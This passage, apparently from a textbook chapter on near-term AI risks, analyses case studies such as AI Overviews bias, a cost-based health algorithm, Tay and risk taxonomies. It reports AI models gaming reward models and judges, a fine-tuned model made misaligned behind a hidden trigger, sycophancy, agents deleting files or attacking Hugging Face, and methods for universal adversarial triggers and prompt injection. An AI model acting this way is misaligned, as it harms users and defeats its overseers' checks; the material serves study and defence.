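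These limits seem the most dependable protection for agents, because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model does. They also help when an agent misbehaves without an attacker. But they don't protect the content of an answer, so a hostile web page could still distort a summary that the user relies on.

### Why published defences failed

Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that other researchers quickly broke most published defences, usually because the inventors had tested them only against existing attacks designed to beat earlier defences. An adaptive attacker instead studies the new defence and builds an attack for it.

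Many broken defences relied on gradient masking, which hides the information that an attack uses without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a system might round every colour value to one of eight levels before passing the image to the model. A very small change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard gradient-based search can't make progress. The defence therefore looks almost perfect when tested with that search. But an attacker can calculate the gradient as though the rounding weren't there, or submit many images and use the model's outputs to work out which changes matter.

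A sound evaluation starts with a stated threat model. Attacks on the defence should stay within it, since a successful attack that makes larger changes to the input doesn't refute a claim about small ones, though it may show that the claim has little practical value. Evaluators should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has everything except a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, which must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's answers. Fresh random noise for each input qualifies, but a fixed random number added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

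Evaluators then have to try as hard as they can to defeat the defence, using several attacks tuned to it. They can also check whether the attacks work. Allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful, and with no limit on the changes it should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the picture. If accuracy stays high without a limit, the attack is faulty. The attacks on Crawford and colleagues' robust model pass this check, since the model's accuracy falls steadily as the limit rises and reaches 1.4% at 32/255.

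Even a careful test of this kind can only set an upper limit on a model's robustness. For example, Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set from which they tried to remove the non-robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model. Li, Wang and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks and found that the robustness was limited. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255.

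Keeping a model secret makes it harder to attack, but is a poor reason to skip the white-box test, which assumes a fully informed attacker. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues think it may be practical to defend a secret model against people who can send it only a few queries. However, adversarial examples often transfer between models, so an attacker can train a similar model, attack that one with unlimited queries, and try the results on the real target. In Nakkiran's experiment, about half of the standard attacks worked on a model that the attacker had never used.

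Language models need the same kind of evaluation. An agent that resists a fixed list of known prompt injections may only have learned to recognise them, just as an image classifier can do well on an old set of adversarial examples. Testers should study the safeguards, write new attacks against them and report how many attempts they made. They should also check which files the agent opened and what it sent, because it can give the user a normal answer after carrying out the attacker's instructions.

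## Hard cases where the four overlap

Real incidents often involve more than one of the four risks. A chatbot may insult people because someone deliberately prompted it to, or a scoring system may treat a group unfairly because its developers chose a poor proxy. Choosing the right remedy then requires identifying the cause as well as the harm.

### Polite warnings about some nationalities

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that when people said they were alone with someone, the answers varied greatly with that person's origin. For *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) searched for "I'm alone with an African" and got advice to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. According to *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for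 an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026), the answer to the same query about a Briton suggested making a cup of tea. The answer for an Italian mentioned charm and "animated conversation", while the one for an Algerian included police numbers and a question about whether the user felt "in danger".

These warnings are a case of biased prediction, because the fault appears when someone compares the answers. None of the warnings is abusive. A frightened person may need to be told to call the police, and a toxicity classifier would have little reason to flag that advice.

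Telling a user to lock the door against an African is arguably demeaning in context, and therefore also toxic, but the insult depends on the contrast with other groups. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports that a query about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, also brought up the warning. Few people would call that an insult to Virginia Beach. It looks overcautious, and the other answers would too if everyone got them.

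Google replied on X that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It added that "these inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group", as quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. According to Shopifreaks, the company also told Futurism, Tangermann and Christian's outlet, that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. This would explain why a warning appeared at all, and the Virginia Beach result supports it. It doesn't explain the answer about tea, because the query about a Briton also contained "alone".

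The size of the bias is unknown because the answers varied. A query about a Haitian returned the answer that origin makes no difference. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced the warning for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". He suspects that results differed by place, time and user, and that Google may also pick answers partly at random. Random answers can make screenshots misleading. If every nationality got a warning half the time, someone who searched once for an Algerian and once for an Italian would have a one in four chance of seeing a warning only for the Algerian, and people share such pairs more readily than unremarkable ones. An audit would have to repeat each query many times and compare how often each one produced a warning.

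Selective sharing probably doesn't explain everything. The French outlet Next asked three chatbots, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, about a range of nationalities. Hajdari reports that all three gave more favourable answers about Western nationalities than about several African ones, and described Romani people as dangerous. Next didn't test AI Overviews, but the chatbots learned from similar text.

As with bias, the remedy is to use matched queries that differ only in the group. A toxicity filter would have let every answer through. By 26 August, the news site HuffPost found that the same prompts produced generic replies or requests for more context. If Shopifreaks is right that the Virginia Beach warning outlasted the warnings about nationalities, Google at first fixed the queries in the news but not the underlying trigger.

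### A health score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so an algorithm scores patients to find those with the greatest need. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They obtained the scores, the data behind them and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

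Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

The algorithm didn't use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict next year's medical costs, as most of the industry did, and it did this about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year on average and white patients $34,059. But the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, by $1,801 a year at the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination. In the notation used for calibration, with $S$ for the score, $C$ for cost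 and $H$ for the number of illnesses,

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid S, \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid S, \text{white}], \qquad \mathbb{E}[H \mid S, \text{Black}] > \mathbb{E}[H \mid S, \text{white}].$$

The score was calibrated for the proxy but biased as a measure of what the proxy stood for. The case therefore involves both bias and goal misspecification, because the misspecified goal caused the harmful, biased prediction.

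#### Before and after the correction

The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm enrolled automatically. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. The difference shows how many places the bias affected, but no working algorithm achieved the higher share, since the swaps relied on health records that a predictor wouldn't have in advance.

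The team also trained three models of its own on the same kind of data, changing only the label, the quantity the model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
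| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

Choosing the health label almost doubled the share of Black patients and identified more of the illness but less of the spending. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which had confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

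#### Why cleaner data would not have helped

The cost records were accurate, so cleaning them would not have helped. A larger or more representative sample would have made the algorithm better at predicting costs, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that an accurate prediction of cost is necessarily biased as a prediction of health.

Some standard fairness checks would even have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically enrolled, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as everyone else. An auditor who looked only for demographic parity would have found no disadvantage. Black patients' costs averaged $8,442, against $7,540 for white patients, because they were ill more often. Reweighting the data to make cost independent of race would probably have lowered their scores and made the bias worse.

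Human review helped little. Doctors made the final choice for most patients, yet 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The researchers found the fault by comparing the score with a different measure of need, which is how one looks for a misspecified goal.

The second label is debatable, because whether a goal is misspecified depends on what the designers wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that the programme partly aimed to save money. For a manager who cared only about saving money, cost was the right target, and the goal would be correctly specified even though Black patients would still be worse off.

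### Abuse provoked by hostile input

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to amuse young Americans, on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The posts were clearly toxic, and a reader could tell this from a single one.

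Classifying the cause is harder, because Lee didn't describe the vulnerability. Many of the posts seem to have come from users telling Tay to repeat their words. In that case the input was hostile but hardly an adversarial example in the usual sense, since the program carried out an instruction correctly and its designers had failed to foresee how people would use it. Tay generated other offensive posts itself. If it had learned them from earlier conversations, the attackers had corrupted its training data, an attack known as data poisoning. Removing the repeat function or filtering posts would stop the echoing, but if a chatbot learns from strangers, someone needs to screen the conversations before it trains on them.

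*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner case. The researchers searched for short sequences of words that would make a model fail regardless of the text they were added to. Like attacks on image classifiers, the search used the model's gradients, here to estimate which word to swap next. One sequence made GPT-2 write racist text even when the rest of the prompt had nothing to do with race. The researchers found it using a small version of the model, and it also worked on a larger one.

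The sequences were mostly gibberish, which would puzzle a human reader but certainly not provoke them into racism, so this is an adversarial example as well as toxic output. By contrast, any human reader would have recognised the goading that Tay and, later, Grok received.

Both labels, toxicity and adversarial example, also matter when choosing a fix. Adversarial training or an input filter might stop known triggers from working, but Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 often wrote abuse after harmless prompts too. Detoxifying the model would reduce that unprovoked abuse but might not stop the triggers from working, so a developer needs both remedies and a separate test for each.

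### Training as an attack on the reward model

An attacker searches for an input $x'$ that a classifier gets wrong. RLHF similarly searches for answers $y$ to which the reward model gives a high score $P(x, y)$, and those answers are inputs to the reward model. An answer that scores high although a person would see that it is worthless meets most of the definition of an adversarial example. On this view, reward hacking in RLHF is an adversarial attack on the reward model, carried out by the training procedure.

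*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for the comparison. It describes a training run in which a language model judged whether answers to reasoning problems were correct. The model in training stopped solving the problems and produced only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted. The researchers then tried similar openings on other judges, including leading commercial models, and often fooled those too. Adversarial images transfer between classifiers in the same way.

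Adversarial training, a defence against attacks, also works when applied to the objective. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained one model to find poor answers that a reward model overrated, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. Models could then train against the improved reward model for longer before they began to exploit it.

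However, nobody in RLHF is trying to cause an error, and this affects which errors come up. Suppose a reward model scores one kind of worthless answer 10 points too high, all other answers score alike, and the starting model writes the worthless kind once in a million attempts. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 1$, the ideal solution multiplies its probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it would make up about 2% of answers. With an error of 20 points, it would make up nearly all of them. But if a training run draws 100,000 answers from the starting model, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them is the worthless kind. An attacker with access to the reward model's weights could search for such answers directly. Training therefore finds common errors, and errors it can reach by small improvements, more easily than isolated ones.

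There is also no perturbation set. In an image attack, the limit on changes guarantees that the correct label stays the same, but a model in training may write anything. The drift penalty limits this only loosely, because it applies to the average.

The comparison fails completely when people share the reward model's mistake. GPT-4o's flattery pleased the users who clicked thumbs-up, so a reward model that scored it highly was predicting their clicks correctly. Adversarial training couldn't have fixed this, because it needs a correct label for each bad answer and the clicks supplied the wrong one. Developers can test for this problem by showing the answer to careful raters. If the raters reject an answer that the reward model scored highly, the reward model needs more robust training. If they approve of it too, the developers need a better source of judgement, such as experts or a check on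 whether the advice worked.

Goal misspecification is the better label in both situations because the error is in the objective and causes harm through training. The label is also more useful in practice because the fix is different. When someone attacks a finished classifier, a patch protects the next user, but repairing a reward model doesn't remove what the main model learned from the earlier version, so the developer also has to retrain the main model.

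### Hostile answers after training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were what the researchers call misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

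A model trained on secure code showed no such change, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. The change also didn't appear in a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the apparent reason for writing the code mattered.

None of the four labels covers this well. Some answers were toxic, but harmful advice in a friendly tone isn't. The effect wasn't mainly a difference between groups, as bias would be. The questions were ordinary, so they weren't adversarial examples, but the team also made a version that gave misaligned answers about half the time when a prompt contained a particular marker and almost never otherwise. Someone could plant such a weakness deliberately, and ordinary tests would miss it.

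Of the four categories, misspecification comes closest to fitting this case. If a company accidentally trained a coding assistant on flawed code, the training objective would differ from what the company intended. But that would explain only the insecure code. Nothing in the training rewarded a wish to enslave people, and a researcher who wanted insecure code would have specified the goal correctly and still got the hostile answers. The best existing name for this is goal misgeneralisation, because the model learned something broader than the examples required and applied it elsewhere.

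Later work helps explain the breadth of the misbehavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' internal activity before and after such training. They found a direction in that activity that was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Pushing the activity along that direction made a normal model misbehave, and pushing it the other way made a misaligned one behave better. Apparently the fine-tuning had strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned from its original training data. This fits the security class result, since a helpful teacher could have written the same code.

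In January 2026, Betley and colleagues published an extended version in *Nature*, in which some models gave misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases. The effect also appeared in base models, which have had no safety training, so it can't simply be the undoing of that training. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, also from 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why models don't learn only the narrow habit. They could train a model to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally, but only by adding a penalty for changes on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave generally, which fitted the examples more efficiently and was more stable. This explains why models learn the broad solution, but not why their original training made general misbehaviour so easy to learn.

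These experiments suggest remedies beyond the usual ones for the four risks. After narrow fine-tuning, developers can test a model on unrelated subjects and monitor the internal direction for changes. Wang and colleagues also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Stating an innocent reason for bad examples also helps. Inoculation prompting, described earlier as a response to reward hacking, relies on the same effect.

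### Is the overlap a defect?

One view is that categories should be mutually exclusive, because otherwise adding their totals counts some incidents twice. If a database lists 40 incidents of toxic output and 30 caused by adversarial examples, and 20 incidents are in both lists, adding the two figures gives 70 incidents when there are only 50. Overlap can also leave a gap in responsibility. A fairness team may audit the health algorithm's selection rates while an engineering team checks its accuracy on costs, and both may approve it.

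On the other view, toxicity and bias are harms, while misspecification and adversarial examples are causes. An incident can therefore involve both a harm and a cause without being hard to classify, just as a patient can have both a fever and an infection.

The second view fits most of these cases better. If developers had treated the health algorithm as only "biased", they would have attempted the wrong repair, while the label "misspecified" alone would have hidden who was losing out. The grid below needs an extra row and column because the four risks don't cover all the harms or all the causes.

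| | Misspecified goal | Hostile input | Another or unknown cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic output** | Grok, told to be engaging | Tay; GPT-2 with triggers | Hostile answers after training on insecure code |
| **Biased prediction** | Health algorithm; toxicity filters that remove minority dialects | No case here | AI Overviews |
| **Other harm** | GPT-4o's flattery; answers that exploit a reward model | EchoLeak's exposure of company data | Dangerous advice after training on insecure code |

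The cell without a case is still useful because it describes something that could happen. A document might contain a hidden instruction for a hiring system to mark down older applicants. A company that tested separately for bias and prompt injection could miss this, because its fairness test would use documents without hidden instructions and its security test would probably check for leaked data.

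The classification of the AI Overviews case is provisional. If a flag on the word "alone" caused the warnings, Google used a keyword as a proxy for danger, and part of the case belongs under goal misspecification. The difference between nationalities would still need another explanation, most likely stereotypes in the training data.

An incident can have more than one cause, even when the two lists are crossed. Grok's instructions and the hostile users in its threads both contributed to its posts, so that incident could also go in the second column. Anyone counting incidents should count each one once, by harm, and record all its causes, since removing any one cause might have prevented the incident.

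## What the list leaves out

The grid of harms and causes needed an extra row and column for incidents that the four risks don't fully describe. Broader classifications of AI risk help identify what is missing, but they sort risks differently, so a category in one may have no exact match in another.

### How broader classifications sort risks

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote two influential classifications of harms from language models. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues described 21 risks in six areas. They revised the areas in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), which also lists 21 risks. The revised areas are discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental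 and socioeconomic harms.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started from the 2022 version and gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications. The risks that most often did not fit Weidinger's six areas concerned system failures, attacks on AI systems, and competition or poor regulation. Goal misspecification belongs to the first group and adversarial examples to the second. Weidinger's scheme therefore has no place for the two causes on the short list, but the list's harms come from only one of the scheme's six areas.

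Slattery and colleagues built two schemes because some earlier classifications sorted risks by cause and others by effect. The causal scheme classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment, with "other" as an option for each. The most common combination, at 18% of the risks, is intentional human action after deployment, such as fraud. A badly chosen objective, if treated as the designers' mistake, is human, unintentional and pre-deployment, a combination that accounts for only 3%. These percentages reflect which risks the writers of risk lists have considered and don't measure how often those risks occur.

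The other MIT scheme sorts risks by effect into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its current edition, version 4, added nine classifications and about 200 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has the narrower purpose of categorising hazards in a chatbot's replies. *AILuminate*, the paper on its safety benchmark, lists 12. Five concern crime or weapons: violent offences, non-violent offences, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. The other seven are hate, defamation, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, and specialised advice on subjects such as health or law. The benchmark has over 24,000 test prompts per language, half of them private so that developers can't train on them. Bias isn't among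 the hazards. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the test covers single exchanges and that bias requires longer context or repeated interactions.

The US standards institute NIST published its profile for generative AI in July 2024. According to the summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, the profile also lists 12 risks, but of several kinds. Some concern content (information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or degrading content). Others concern truth (confabulation, meaning confident false statements, and information integrity). The rest are data privacy, information security, intellectual property, harmful bias, environmental impacts, how people and AI systems work together, and faults in components from other suppliers. NIST covers attacks in more detail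 in a separate document. A draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November classifies them by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

| Classification | Sorts by | Size | Place of the four risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Kind of harm | 21 risks in 6 areas | Toxicity and bias share an area; neither cause has one |
| MIT, causal scheme | Responsible entity, intent, timing | 3 questions with 3 answers each | Depends on how each incident arose |
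| MIT, domain scheme | Area of effect | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | All four have a place |
| MLCommons | Content of one reply | 12 hazards | Part of toxicity, under hate; a separate benchmark for jailbreaks |
| NIST profile | Mixed | 12 risks | Toxicity under two headings, bias under one, attacks under information security |

### The four risks among MIT's domains

Toxic output belongs in MIT's first domain, discrimination and toxicity, under "exposure to toxic content". That subdomain is much wider than abuse and includes pornography and encouragement of illegal acts. Biased prediction falls in the same domain but is split between two subdomains. Stereotypes about dialect speakers would go under unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, and the *Gender Shades* results under unequal performance across groups.

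Slattery and colleagues cover adversarial examples twice. They place deliberate attacks, including altered inputs and jailbreaks, under security vulnerabilities in the second domain. They also mention adversarial inputs under "lack of capability or robustness" in the seventh domain, system failures. The first entry is about what the attacker does, and the second is about how the model responds.

Goal misspecification fits least well. It belongs in the seventh domain, in a subdomain that mentions reward hacking but is titled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". That title suits an agent that cheats on its tasks better than it suits the health algorithm, which only predicted costs. Someone sorting by effect would probably file the algorithm under unfair discrimination, and the record would then omit its misspecified goal.

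The four risks fall under six of the 24 subdomains. The 74 classifications cover eight subdomains on average, with a range of one to 20, so this list isn't unusually narrow. Its coverage is uneven, though, because all six subdomains are in three of the seven domains.

The AI Incident Database gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A language model has sorted 988 of its incidents by MIT domain:

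| MIT domain | Which of the four belong there | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Toxic output, biased prediction | 219 |
| Privacy and security | Adversarial examples | 76 |
| Misinformation | None | 109 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | None | 283 |
| Human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm | None | 40 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | Goal misspecification, adversarial examples | 261 |

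The domains that include none of the four risks contain 432 incidents, or 44% of the total. The true share left out is probably higher, because the other domains also contain incidents that fit none of the four. The 76 incidents in the second row include privacy leaks, and 253 of the 261 in the last row are failures of capability or robustness, many of them ordinary mistakes that involve neither an attacker nor a wrong objective.

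The counts depend on what people choose to report, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that this biases the sample. Classifying incidents automatically adds some error. In a pilot described in the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight models classified ten incidents. Most of the models matched the experts' agreed domains about as often as the experts had matched each other, but ten incidents are too few to show how large the error is.

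### Present-day risks without a place

#### False statements

A model can state an invented court case or drug dose in the same tone as a fact. Researchers call this hallucination or confabulation. An invented dose is not toxic or biased, and a model can produce one in response to an ordinary question, without an adversarial input, but it can still harm a patient. The database has 105 incidents under false or misleading information, compared with 115 under unfair discrimination and misrepresentation.

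One cause of false statements is a misspecified goal. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts $c$ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right gains on average by answering if

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With no penalty ($c = 0$), even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making, but when $c = 1$, the model does better by saying it doesn't know unless it is more likely to be right than wrong.

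A better grader can't remove every false statement. Slattery and colleagues also list errors in the training data, outdated knowledge and the randomness with which models choose words as causes. A model may also be confident and wrong, and will then answer whatever the penalty for errors. False statements therefore need their own tests, which compare answers with known facts and count wrong answers separately from refusals to guess.

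#### Loss of privacy

A model may repeat personal details from its training data, or correctly infer something that a person never disclosed. Such an answer can be polite, and its accuracy makes the harm worse. Users also leak data themselves. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes a Reddit post about a junior employee who pasted more than 200 customer records into a chatbot while fixing a database query. No test of the model's answers would have revealed that leak. Of the 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms in the paper's dataset, 74,000 (13%) concerned privacy.

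#### Deliberate misuse

A model with none of the four faults could still be ideal for fraud, because a fraudster who clones a relative's voice needs the model to work well. Misuse is also the largest domain in the incident count. Of its 283 incidents, 193 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, 84 were disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns, and only six involved cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. These figures measure how often people reported each kind of misuse rather than how much damage it did, and a single successful attack on a power grid could do more harm than all the scams together.

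#### Over-reliance and emotional dependence

People can trust a chatbot too much even if each answer is reasonable. TIME found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents involving human-computer interaction rose. These include what the magazine calls "ChatGPT psychosis", an informal name for mental health crises linked to chatbot use.

Dependence can also cause distress when a product changes. Rowe and colleagues found about 8,500 posts from people grieving for an AI companion, 1.5% of their collection. The posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. OpenAI had to correct the same model's flattery in April 2025. Removing a fault that users enjoy can therefore hurt people who have come to depend on it, and a developer who tests only the new model's answers won't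 notice.

#### Effects on work and information

AI may reduce the number of jobs, make the remaining ones more monotonous, or fill the web with so much generated text that people stop trusting what they read. These effects build up across many products, so a developer can't find them by examining one model. They also rarely produce an event that someone can report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* recorded no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, but that count is a poor measure of the size of the problem.

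### A list of harms built from Reddit posts

Most risk lists come from experts. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, started instead from what people complain about online. They took 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and left out the comments because their data included only some of them. The procedure had four main steps, all of which used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite:

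1. The model picked out posts that described a harm from AI or serious distress about one, which left 575,000.
2. It summarised each post and extracted short descriptions of the problem, such as "API token leaks".
3. It merged similar descriptions, in batches of 200, into a list of 43,000, then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
4. It assigned each post to one or more of them.

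The researchers checked each stage by hand. In a sample of 100 posts, 35 of the 50 that the model had selected concerned an AI harm, which suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts in the collection don't belong there. One of the 50 rejected posts also concerned an AI harm, so the filter may have missed up to 100,000 relevant posts among the millions it rejected, although one post is very weak evidence for that figure.

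Frustration with a product was the most common category, at 45% of posts. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies came next at 16%, followed by psychological distress at 14%. A post could fall into several categories, and many people who described another harm were also frustrated.

Two of the researchers then compared the result with MIT's 24 subdomains. The Reddit list fully covered 13, partly covered eight and did not cover three. The missing ones concern society as a whole or abstract questions, such as the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. Among the partial matches, the Reddit list includes cyberattacks but not weapons development. A few posts mentioned the missing subjects, but not enough to produce a subcategory.

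MIT, in turn, has no specific entry for unpredictable pay set by algorithms for delivery drivers and other gig workers, companies that train models on users' data without consent, extra work for employees when managers adopt AI too early, or grief over a discontinued AI companion. Some of these would fit under a broader MIT heading, but a developer who read only "compromise of privacy" might not think of a setting that turns data collection back on after every update, which Reddit users complained about.

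The Reddit list also differs from the four risks. It has a category for bias, with a subcategory for hiring, and another category for prompt injection and jailbreaks. None of its 47 subcategories is specifically for abusive output, but one covers moderation that wrongly blocks harmless content. Perhaps users now encounter overcautious filters more often than insults, as one would expect if safety training has worked. The list also has no category for misspecified goals. When an agent deletes a user's files, the user can't see the objective the agent was trained on.

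Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, and over 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer. People who don't know that an algorithm rejected them can't post about it, so the method is better at finding new harms than at measuring how common they are. It is also fast, since complaints about GPT-4o appeared within days of the change, whereas experts may take months or years to revise a classification.

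### Short lists and long lists

A short list is easy to remember, and each of the four risks comes with tests and remedies that a developer can use. Many of MIT's subdomains don't. For example, "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics" are serious problems, but an engineer can't test a model for them. A long list also leaves less time for each risk. A team with 120 hours for testing could spend 30 on each of the four risks, but only five on each of 24 subdomains. The MIT repository doesn't help the team choose between them, because it doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are.

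Naming a risk is also much easier than testing for it. An early version of the MLCommons list named 13 hazards but had tests for only seven, according to the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*. The current benchmark tests for all 12 of its hazards, but this took thousands of prompts.

The argument for a long list is that people seldom test for what they haven't listed. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy in GPT-4o. The MLCommons grade doesn't cover bias, so a chatbot can get a good grade and still treat groups unequally. A buyer who takes the grade for a general certificate of safety won't know this. Similarly, a developer could reduce all four risks and still sell a product that gives false medical advice and leaks its users' secrets.

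Long lists have gaps too. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in only 7% of the classifications that Slattery and colleagues collected. Politics can also change what an official list contains. NIST's profile supplements a general risk framework that NIST (2023) published the year before. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework. Similar changes to the profile could affect its entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. The risks would stay the same, but companies that use the profile as a checklist might stop looking for them.

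The short list is better for teaching and for working out why a particular model misbehaves, because it separates the damage from the fault. A longer list is better for deciding whether to release or buy a product, recording incidents and writing rules, since an omission there can leave people unprotected. One compromise would be to add misuse and false statements to the four, which would bring in domains with another 392 incidents and raise the listed domains' share of the total from 56% to 96%. Privacy should also be a separate item, because tests for adversarial examples don't cover ordinary leaks. Even seven items would leave out emotional dependence and the effects on work, which incident reports rarely capture.

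A company can also use both kinds of list, reading the long one to find the risks that apply and then choosing a test for each. To cover the four risks for the invented hiring assistant, the company would check the letters, the selection rates, the ranking objective and any hidden text in CVs. By reading MIT's subdomains, it would also find that the assistant might credit an applicant with a degree she doesn't have, reveal one candidate's details to another, or produce rankings that busy staff accept without reading the CVs. The company could test for the first by comparing summaries with the original CVs, and for the second by asking the assistant for other people's data. To test for the third, it would have to observe its own staff, for example by inserting a few obviously wrong rankings and counting how many they correct.

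## Is near-term the right label?

People who call these four risks near-term often mean more than that the risks exist today. The label carries an argument with four premises:

1. The four risks already harm people.
2. They differ in kind from the dangers that people expect of far more capable systems, such as a loss of human control.
3. They therefore form a class of their own.
4. In a stronger version, they also deserve priority over those other dangers.

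Someone can accept the first premise and reject the rest.

### Documented harm and laboratory weakness

A documented harm is an event in which somebody was hurt. An experiment that makes a model fail shows a weakness, which establishes a risk if people use that model, but it doesn't show that anyone has been hurt.

Evidence for toxic output comes mostly from real events. Like Tay nine years earlier, Grok posted antisemitic messages in public, where the people they abused could read them.

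Evidence of biased prediction comes from both real use and experiments. The US health algorithm put Black patients at a disadvantage. Nobody lost a job or a loan in the studies of dialect, CVs and mortgage applications, but the results show what an employer or lender would risk by relying on such a model.

Goal misspecification affected the public through the health algorithm and GPT-4o's flattery, while the circling boat and o3's broken promises occurred only in simulations and tests. Tests can also affect outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one. Incident reports probably understate the risk because users can't see a system's objective.

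Of the four risks, adversarial examples are the one for which the evidence comes most from the laboratory. Hoffmann found that most recorded attacks on AI systems took place in experiments, and the altered photographs that fool image classifiers have mainly fooled researchers' own models. EchoLeak was a flaw in a product that companies were using, which makes it a present risk, but the flaw alone doesn't show that anyone stole data. Successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet, so a shortage of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

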